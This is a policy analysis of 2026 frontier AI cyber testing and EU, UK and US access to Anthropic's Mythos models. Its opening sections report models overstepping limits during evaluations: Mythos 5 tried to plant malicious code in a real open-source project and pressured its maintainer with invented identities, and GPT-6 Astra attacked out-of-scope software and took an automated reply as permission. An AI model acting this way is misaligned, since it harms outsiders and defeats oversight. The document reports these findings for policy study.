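In late July AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models on two cyber ranges. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 such actions. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

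Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some later runs found and used instructions that an earlier one had left online, so the 21% of Mythos 5 runs is not a general rate.

AISI's own choices contributed to this behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. These factors explain only part of the behaviour, because in some runs a model did the same even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish whether the model knew that it was dealing with real people.

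The incident also showed that AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation live. Its security team noticed the activity only through general monitoring. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It has since promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and it plans an independent review with METR. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar accidents in their own tests that summer.

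In September AISI studied the behaviour in a simulated environment, including a simulated internet, where it could do no damage. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, again with the cyber filters off. The model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Even after AISI made the limits explicit in the instructions, GPT-6 Astra occasionally crossed them. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

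The main weakness of this test is that a model may behave differently if it notices that its surroundings are simulated. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing the three models under the same conditions than for predicting what any of them would do on the real internet. They also relate to loss of control, which the Code of Practice treats as a separate risk from the cyber offence tested in April.

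### A harder network in December

After April, AISI built tougher ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate Windows networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that monitors each machine for attacks. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy contains no route that AISI planted for the attacker to find.

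AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI announced on 1 December that two had. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took administrator control of the research network in all 11 of its completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

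The time and cost of a typical successful run also fell quickly, from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

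The result does not settle the question that AISI left open in April. Zero Energy had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects login details because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. This time AISI did not allow internet access. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without any login details. The test therefore shows much more about what the models can do inside a network than about how they would get in.

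Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, points to the same gap. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not break into fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on tasks that tested avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, so a live security team might still catch it.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly cautioned that the Zero Energy result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He advised organisations to find and fix flaws within hours, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. Large organisations typically take 30 to 60 days to install a fix, so few could follow that advice soon.

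### Why Britain could test so early

AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with the leading developers, as Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* notes. These relationships were several years old by the time of Mythos Preview. AISI had announced an office in San Francisco by May 2024. With its American counterpart, it published pre-release tests of an Anthropic model that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

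In return, AISI looks for weaknesses in the developers' safeguards, which the developers can then repair before criminals find them. AISI gets to test models with the filters off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

Such work needs people whom AI companies also want to hire. By April 2026, AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, including researchers recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. It could offer technical experts double the normal civil service salary because the government counted the cost as research and development, under capital spending. A procedure called "class approvals" sped up hiring. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, whose technology specialists work on annually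 renewable contracts for at most six years.

Money and staff numbers do not fully explain AISI's access, since the AI Office had more than 125 staff of its own. AISI's lack of power to punish companies may also have helped. A company that shows a regulator a dangerous model with its safeguards off may be handing over evidence for a later case, a risk it does not run with AISI. But Germany's BSI had no power over Anthropic either and had got no further than talks, so technical skill and established relationships probably counted for more.

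The Decoder reported that AISI had tested at least 16 models by April 2026, but had tested only three frontier models before their public launch.

### Six days, then a letter

AISI published its Mythos Preview results on 13 April. Two days later the government sent an open letter to business leaders about the increased risk and how they should respond. In Farrell's view, few governments had ever reacted so quickly to a new model.

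The test results came with familiar advice: install updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. AISI also pointed businesses to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme that covers basic protections. These recommendations did not depend on testing Mythos Preview, but the tests gave the government a reason to urge businesses to act at once, and evidence that the threat was more than a developer's marketing. The letter placed no obligation on businesses, so they may not have followed it.

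The government also tried frontier models on its own software. It gave teams access to models and let them build their own tools, according to *When AI leaves the lab*, an official account of the trial. Much British government code is public, so the teams could share it with the model providers after little extra checking. Public code was also a sensible place to start because attackers can read it too.

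### Results without the power to act on them

Britain had better information about Mythos Preview than the EU, but no legal power over its developer, Anthropic. The government could warn businesses and strengthen its own systems, but it could not require Anthropic to submit the model for testing or to keep it off the market, both of which Anthropic had chosen to do. Farrell argues that the ideal response would combine British expertise with the EU's enforcement powers.

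The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows what this lack of power can mean in practice, since the decision was OpenAI's alone. OpenAI said that AISI tested a version of the model before release. But the company put the model on the market two weeks before AISI published its findings, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, and the company may well have been right to release it.

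In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. A law could require developers to give AISI access before release, or let ministers delay a model that fails a test. It would also end AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill, which they might withdraw if a finding stopped a lucrative launch. But companies might then treat AISI as a regulator and volunteer less. Legislation is also slow compared with the pace of AI development. AISI's hardest range took five months to build and was obsolete before the year ended.

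The government has not ruled out a law. "We will legislate wherever necessary," said the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in October, though he added that Britain would not look to law alone. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without enforcement. The comparison is a good argument for a body like AISI but a weaker one for leaving it without powers, because the factory inspectors had a law to enforce.

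By the end of November the government's tone had become more urgent. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools had assisted an attack that forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. He also said Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That figure is hard to assess without knowing how officials determine whether AI assisted an attack. AISI had written to him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations".

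On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and proposed four international guardrails, including independent checks on how developers manage risk. He wants the G20 to agree on them during Britain's 2027 presidency. He asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, so British testing remains voluntary. The latest budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

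The government has also promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. These duties would fall on the organisations that attackers target and, as the government describes it, the bill would not give AISI any power over the companies that build the models.

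## April to September 2026: how the EU sought access to the models

In April, AISI was testing Mythos Preview, but no EU body could use the model. ENISA was testing one of Anthropic's Mythos models by September, after five months of requests, public pressure and negotiation.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic distributed Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers Broadcom and NVIDIA, the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also took part. Anthropic did not name them, but said that they build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised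 participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Semafor reported that the original group included no organisation based in the EU. According to the Slovak news site info.sk, AISI was the only body outside the United States with access.

Anthropic argued for limiting access to a small group because it expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. At the launch, it warned that the capabilities could spread "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". A general release would have helped attackers just as early, and filters could not yet prevent this. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had good enough safeguards.

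It also made sense to begin with large software makers. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, the fix can protect millions of people who have no access to the model. Later participants will tend to have fewer users, and each adds another organisation where a dishonest employee could misuse the model.

This reasoning does less to justify excluding public authorities. A national cybersecurity agency may maintain no important software, but it has to warn hospitals and power companies about flaws in the software they use. As The Next Web pointed out, European agencies that could not see the model's findings could not check whether their own systems were affected.

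### Eight agencies and one conversation

In April, POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder's account of the survey. Claudia Plattner, the head of the BSI, said the talks had given her agency a meaningful insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* quotes her as expecting "upheavals in dealing with security vulnerabilities". She also saw a question of national and European sovereignty.

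Eight agencies are a small sample, and some of the others may have preferred not to talk about their contacts. Among the EU's own bodies, ENISA declined to say whether it was in touch with Anthropic. The AI Office was in regular contact with the company because Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, but POLITICO got no answer when it asked whether these talks covered Mythos.

The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, was clearer on 6 May. She told the European Parliament's internal market committee that her office had held some discussions with Anthropic but had not obtained Mythos (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). She also said the office had analysed the model and found significant capabilities. Without access, it presumably had to rely on what Anthropic and AISI had published.

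Anthropic declined the committee's invitation to the hearing, citing the short notice. That month 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and called for ENISA to get access. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to obtain Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

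ENISA itself was calmer. Hans de Vries, its director of operations, told the committee to expect a difficult few years but no "doomsday". He said companies were already repairing their software successfully with less sophisticated models that anyone could buy. CERT-EU's results with publicly available models support him. So European defenders were not helpless without access to the new model, but EU officials could not check for themselves how much more dangerous it was.

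### OpenAI makes its own offer

On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that security teams could already use the ordinary GPT-5.5 through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

Four days later OpenAI announced an EU Cyber Action Plan. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission to offer access and said the company had begun to contact member states. The plan would open GPT-5.5-Cyber to European businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies, including the AI Office, which supervises OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026).

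Some companies already had GPT-5.5 by then. Raconteur named Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA, the telecoms company Telefónica, the security firm Sophos and the broker Scalable Capital, and said there were dozens more. It isn't clear how many of them also received the Cyber version, but even the ordinary model was close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that these capabilities would spread. In its general cybersecurity plan of April, OpenAI argued that defensive tools should therefore go to trusted users throughout society, whereas Anthropic had concluded that it should begin with a few dozen organisations. Commercial interest may explain part of the difference. OpenAI could present itself to European governments as the more helpful company while the Commission was considering whether to classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which would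 bring stricter duties under EU law.

The offer probably also had fewer legal consequences for OpenAI than a similar one would have had for Anthropic. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, so it already had to meet the AI Act's duties for that model. Anthropic could still argue that Mythos Preview was not on the EU market.

### An offer in June, with the terms still open

Commission officials travelled to San Francisco and met Anthropic on 29 May. The company told the Commission over the following weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On Monday, 1 June, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier cautiously confirmed the news.

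It is unclear why Anthropic changed its mind. The Next Web credited pressure from the European Central Bank and finance ministers as well as the Commission's efforts. OpenAI's offer three weeks earlier may also have helped, because it meant Anthropic was withholding access that a competitor was willing to give.

ENISA had only received an offer of access, although several headlines announced that it had gained access. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official said that the agency did not have active access, and the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quotes a source close to the talks who said the next priority was an agreement on terms and secure access.

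Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that one of the open terms was how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. A provider that restricts a model has good reason to check who is using it and for what. But an American company might learn from ENISA's records of its work with Mythos where European public systems had unrepaired flaws. Even without those records, users of Mythos Preview had to send their code to Anthropic or to one of three American cloud services, because the model was available only through them. ENISA therefore had to consider its own security as well as Anthropic's.

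### Who counts as a trusted user

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to the roughly 50 it had started with. The new organisations included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic again declined to name them, though a spokesperson told Reuters that some were government organisations (Dastin, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the countries included France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

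Some organisations in EU countries may therefore have used Mythos Preview months before the EU's cybersecurity agency used any Mythos model. Their start dates are not public, and each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

The general criterion Anthropic gave for choosing partners was that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

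*Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in July that the Commission nevertheless complained that companies often choose their first testers without enough transparency. This seems a fair criticism of Glasswing. An organisation that Anthropic had passed over could not tell whether its software mattered too little, its security was too weak, or Anthropic had not thought of it. The published criterion also does not explain why AISI had the model in April and ENISA did not, since neither public body maintains software that 100 million people rely on.

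Some secrecy is justified, since a full list of participants would show thieves where to look for access to the model. But Anthropic could have published the security requirements and an application procedure without naming any participants. The company might reply that it had to act within weeks and had no established procedure to follow.

Yoshua Bengio raised a more basic objection, telling POLITICO in April that it was deeply concerning for companies rather than regulators to decide how to handle such risks. Better criteria would not meet this objection as long as Anthropic wrote and applied them. The Commission responded in July by announcing a blueprint for structured access, which Sioli hoped would influence providers' choice of trusted users.

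### What ENISA had in July, and in September

Bertuzzi also wrote on 7 July that European authorities and ENISA had "gained restricted access" to Mythos through Project Glasswing. That would mean ENISA had access two months earlier than the Commission later announced, but statements by those involved suggest otherwise.

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | Statement on ENISA's access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
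| 1 June | Commission | Welcomed developments on "potential future access" | info.sk |
| Early June | ENISA official | No active access yet | Digital Watch |
| 14 July | Anthropic | Welcomed "constructive conversations" with ENISA | White |
| 10 September | Commission | ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it" | The New Indian Express |

Donny Greenberg, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, made the July statement to the Parliament's internal market committee. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Greenberg spoke about cooperation with ENISA and what Glasswing had achieved. The members were already annoyed that the company had not sent its head of public policy. Greenberg would have had good reason to mention ENISA's use of the model if the agency had been using it.

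The September statement is the first official confirmation that ENISA had a Mythos model. Regnier made it on a Thursday, and AFP reported it in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Bertuzzi covered the news that day in Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The Euronews headline counts the three months from June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners.

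The July report therefore probably treated the June offer as if Anthropic had already delivered the model. ENISA may have used the older Mythos Preview in the summer and then received Mythos 5 in September, but neither the Commission nor Anthropic said so in these statements. American export controls would also have made a June handover difficult, because for a time they required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos models.

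Regnier's statement supports the report about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He said that ENISA had previously received OpenAI's latest models, including that one. AFP and Reuters both quoted him, so their reports reflect one official statement rather than two independent confirmations. The Reuters text appears in Boursorama's *L'agence européenne de cybersécurité s'est vu accorder l'accès au modèle d'IA Mythos*. Regnier mentioned testing only for Mythos 5, whereas The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported tests of both models.

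The Next Web contrasted the five months the EU had waited for Mythos with the week or so between GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September and Regnier's statement. The difference partly reflects release policies. Anthropic had never made Mythos 5 generally available, so ENISA was asking for an exception, whereas GPT-6 Astra was a newly released product.

### What ENISA may do with the models

The Commission said in June that it wanted "a clear picture on the potential risks". ENISA might also use Mythos 5 defensively, to look for flaws in software that European authorities depend on. Assessing the risk means testing how far the model can carry an attack, while a defender mainly needs a list of flaws to fix.

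Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported that Anthropic lets members of Project Glasswing share their findings with security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the media. If the same rules apply to ENISA, it can warn national agencies, which do not have the model, about flaws it finds. But Regnier did not describe the terms ENISA finally accepted, including the one about Anthropic's access to EU systems.

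It was also unclear which version ENISA had. Anthropic had released another restricted version, Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, and neither the company nor the Commission said how ENISA's version was set up. AISI's cyber tests used versions with the developer's filters switched off. If ENISA's version has them on, the agency can test the safeguards but may learn little about what an attacker could do after getting past them.

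The Commission reported no findings when it announced the testing, perhaps because ENISA had only just begun. ENISA has no powers of its own over providers, so if it found a serious problem, it would have to take the evidence to the AI Office or persuade the company to act.

The September announcement did not include national agencies. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in June it had partnerships with France, Germany, Poland and EU institutions. An agency such as the BSI could therefore get help directly from OpenAI, but for Mythos it might depend on what ENISA chose or was allowed to pass on.

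### Could the EU have demanded the model in April?

Anthropic was free to refuse the Commission's requests for access until 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Sioli reminded the Parliament of that date in May, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Virkkunen wrote to a member of the Parliament that requests for information and access "will become mandatory" in August, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

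The Commission could still ask for information, and was seeking it on Mythos's systemic risks under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to a Courthouse News report cited by Tech Jacks Solutions. In May Regnier said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed". This gave Anthropic a reason to reach an agreement before August, though apparently not a strong enough reason to complete one.

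The second obstacle was that the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. This obstacle would have remained even if the powers had started earlier. Laura Caroli, a researcher who had helped draft the Act, told POLITICO that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the market. Technology companies also dispute that the rules apply before a launch.

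A restricted release can count as placing a model on the market under the Act. Article 3(9) defines this as making the model available on the EU market for the first time. Article 3(10) defines making it available as supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays. Neither definition sets a minimum number of customers or requires the model to be on sale to everyone.

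Project Glasswing looks like a commercial activity. Anthropic set prices for Mythos Preview of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once a participant's free credits ran out. It also sold access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's ordinary business services. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The partners' use of the model on their own software is hard to describe as mere testing, although Anthropic called the release a "gated research preview".

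It is less clear whether Anthropic supplied the model on the *EU* market in April. Anthropic named only some of its partners, all of them American. If an American company used Mythos Preview only in the United States, Anthropic could reasonably argue that it had supplied nothing in the EU. That argument would be weaker if the company's engineers in Dublin or Munich also used the model. Anthropic has not said where its partners ran it.

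Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's internal use of its own model can also count as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service offered in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. This would cover Mythos Preview if, for example, Anthropic relied on it to run a service for European customers. It probably does not cover cases like Microsoft's use of Mythos to check its own products for flaws, because Microsoft was a customer and not the provider.

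The June expansion greatly weakened Anthropic's position. Once a company in Germany or France could use Mythos Preview for its business, it was hard to argue that the model was not available on the EU market. The Commission could have argued that the model was available once it gained the power to act on that argument in August.

But the Act's power of access is narrower than many of the politicians' demands. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks. It does not entitle ENISA, a bank or a national agency to use the model to protect its own systems. Even with full powers in April, the EU would have needed Anthropic's agreement for such use.

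The law may also have discouraged Anthropic from including Europeans. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that leaving Europe out was rational because a release there would have exposed the company to strict scrutiny. The article also blames Europe's shortage of AI expertise and American distrust of its allies. Bertuzzi reported that OpenAI and Anthropic preferred to have AISI evaluate their models because AISI has no regulatory power.

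This probably explains some of the caution in April. It explains later events less well. Anthropic brought in partners from EU countries in June, two months before the Commission could enforce the rules, and gave ENISA a newer model after enforcement had begun. Regnier attributed that access to "constructive engagement" and did not mention the Commission's new powers. Such an agreement spared both sides a dispute over whether Glasswing had placed Mythos on the EU market, but left that question open for the next restricted model.

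## June 2026: American export controls and Europe's dependence

On 12 June 2026, while ENISA was still discussing terms with Anthropic, the American government ordered the company to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic was willing to share the models with Europe, but the order prevented it from doing so until the end of the month.

### The order and its legal basis

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with filters strict enough to also block many harmless cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

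US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter on a Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the instrument as an "is-informed" letter. In such a letter, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used these letters for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). It had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

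Lutnick gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations allow the department to require a licence when an item might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to Reuters, which saw the letter (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

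It is doubtful that these laws cover a model like Fable 5, because its users never receive a copy. They send requests to a data centre and get answers back. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the department did not yet have that power. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to have the order annulled. The outcome matters to Europeans because, if remote use counts as an export, the American government can cut them off from other American cloud services in the same way.

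### How the suspension ended

Both sides agree that the order caused Fable 5's suspension. Anthropic also cut off Americans, though the order did not require it, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for all users | Off for all users |
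| 26 June | Still off | Allowed for more than 100 American companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Access restored, but wider foreign access still under discussion |

The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and users waited one more day for Fable 5.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but the government has not published an assessment refuting it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told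 Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and had not been reviewed by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases. It also promised the American government earlier access to powerful new models, so officials can test them and their safeguards before broad release. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

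Access to Mythos 5 did not immediately return to what it had been before the order. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for its international partners. A European company could therefore need Washington's approval in practice, even though the law no longer required a licence.

### What Europeans lost

European users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. After only three days with the model, few can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and European organisations already using the older Mythos Preview could presumably continue, although Anthropic did not mention them specifically.

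The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among those cut off. This is probably wrong about ENISA, because a week earlier The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* had described the agency as about to discuss Anthropic's offer of access. ENISA lost the prospect of using the model, at least for a time.

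The British government fared no better, despite AISI's long relationship with Anthropic. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports, citing an unnamed source, that the government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

The Commission objected to how the American export controls treated allies. Its spokesman, Regnier, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He did not dispute that the models raised serious security concerns.

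### Two parties that can withdraw a model

Until June, Europeans had complained about Anthropic's choice of partners. The order showed that a foreign government could overrule that choice. This is harder for the EU to deal with because its main leverage over Anthropic is the AI Act, which does not require providers to serve Europe and gives the Commission no power over the US government. To get access back, Brussels had to hold talks with the White House.

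The US government can sometimes restrict access to a model without ordering the developer to do so. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July Kessler reminded companies that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure in a presidential order of 2 June. Under that procedure, a developer can show officials a model up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose the first users. A new model may therefore be unavailable to Europeans without any public decision that they could challenge.

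American officials objected that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). They might object to a European bank or telecoms operator with Chinese suppliers on the same grounds, even if it met Anthropic's security requirements.

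### The EU's own export rules

The EU has its own law on dual-use exports, Regulation 2021/821. Its list of controlled items covers some cyber tools but has had no entry for general-purpose AI models. The listed tools include certain equipment for intercepting communications and software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", which gets around a computer's protections to extract data or change how programs run.

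A model like Mythos 5 can write intrusion software, but it is hard to call it specially designed for that purpose, because its developer also built it for many other tasks. An automated attack system built around such a model might qualify. Open-weight models would usually fall outside the list anyway, because it exempts software in the public domain.

National authorities can require a licence for unlisted items in some situations, such as when an item may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. Member states can also add controls for reasons of public security. A European government could therefore try to stop a company such as France's Mistral from exporting a dangerous model. But the regulation covers exports from the EU, so it did not help in June, when Europe needed something from abroad.

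### Plans for a European frontier model

The Commission had begun to address this dependence before the order. Its Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June included a strategy to support and secure open-source software. It also opened consultations on a European fund that would buy stakes in technology companies to attract private investors. The Commission had also recently proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would expand Europe's data centres, treat frontier AI projects as priorities and give them a share of the EU's computing power. The act needs the approval of the Parliament and the member states.

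The European Commission set out its plans for European models in the third part of its July Action Plan. EUROPA, a consortium that had won a competition for access to the EU's supercomputers, is to build an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages. The Commission also said it would keep working with France and Germany on a "European Frontier AI Initiative" to pursue risky research, attract talent and help researchers found companies.

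The Franco-German plan seems to have grown into the European Future AI Initiative, which seven countries launched in Paris on 2 December. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a non-profit laboratory that will hire researchers and share out computing time. The countries are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, which is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. The laboratory will study models of the physical world, training methods and simulation, so building a European Mythos is not its main aim.

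Some measures in the third part of the Action Plan do not require a frontier model. The Commission plans a competition to build an AI system that helps security teams repair flaws. It also wants to let organisations run existing models on the EU's own computers for cyber defence, though it set no date for this.

### The money

The Commission estimates that independent frontier capabilities will require "hundreds of billions of euro", and that public budgets can cover only part of this. The Action Plan gives no calculation or timetable, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. The sums announced so far differ widely in kind.

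| Sum | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | AI tools for cybersecurity and the security of AI | EU funding up to the end of the current budget |
| €100 million | Defence technology start-ups, including AI and cyber companies | Investments planned by the end of 2026 |
| Over €1 billion | First phase of the European Future AI Initiative | Announced; includes computing time and engineering help |
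| Over €3 billion | About 30 projects by 80 companies | Presented in December 2026 |
| €20 billion | Large data centres for training AI | Fund planned in February 2025 |
| €200 billion | AI investment in general | Target for public and private money, including the €20 billion |

Only the last sum is close to the estimate, but it is a target for all kinds of AI investment, including ordinary businesses' use of AI, according to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*. "Hundreds of billions" means at least €200 billion, and the billion euros for the new laboratory is about half a percent of that minimum.

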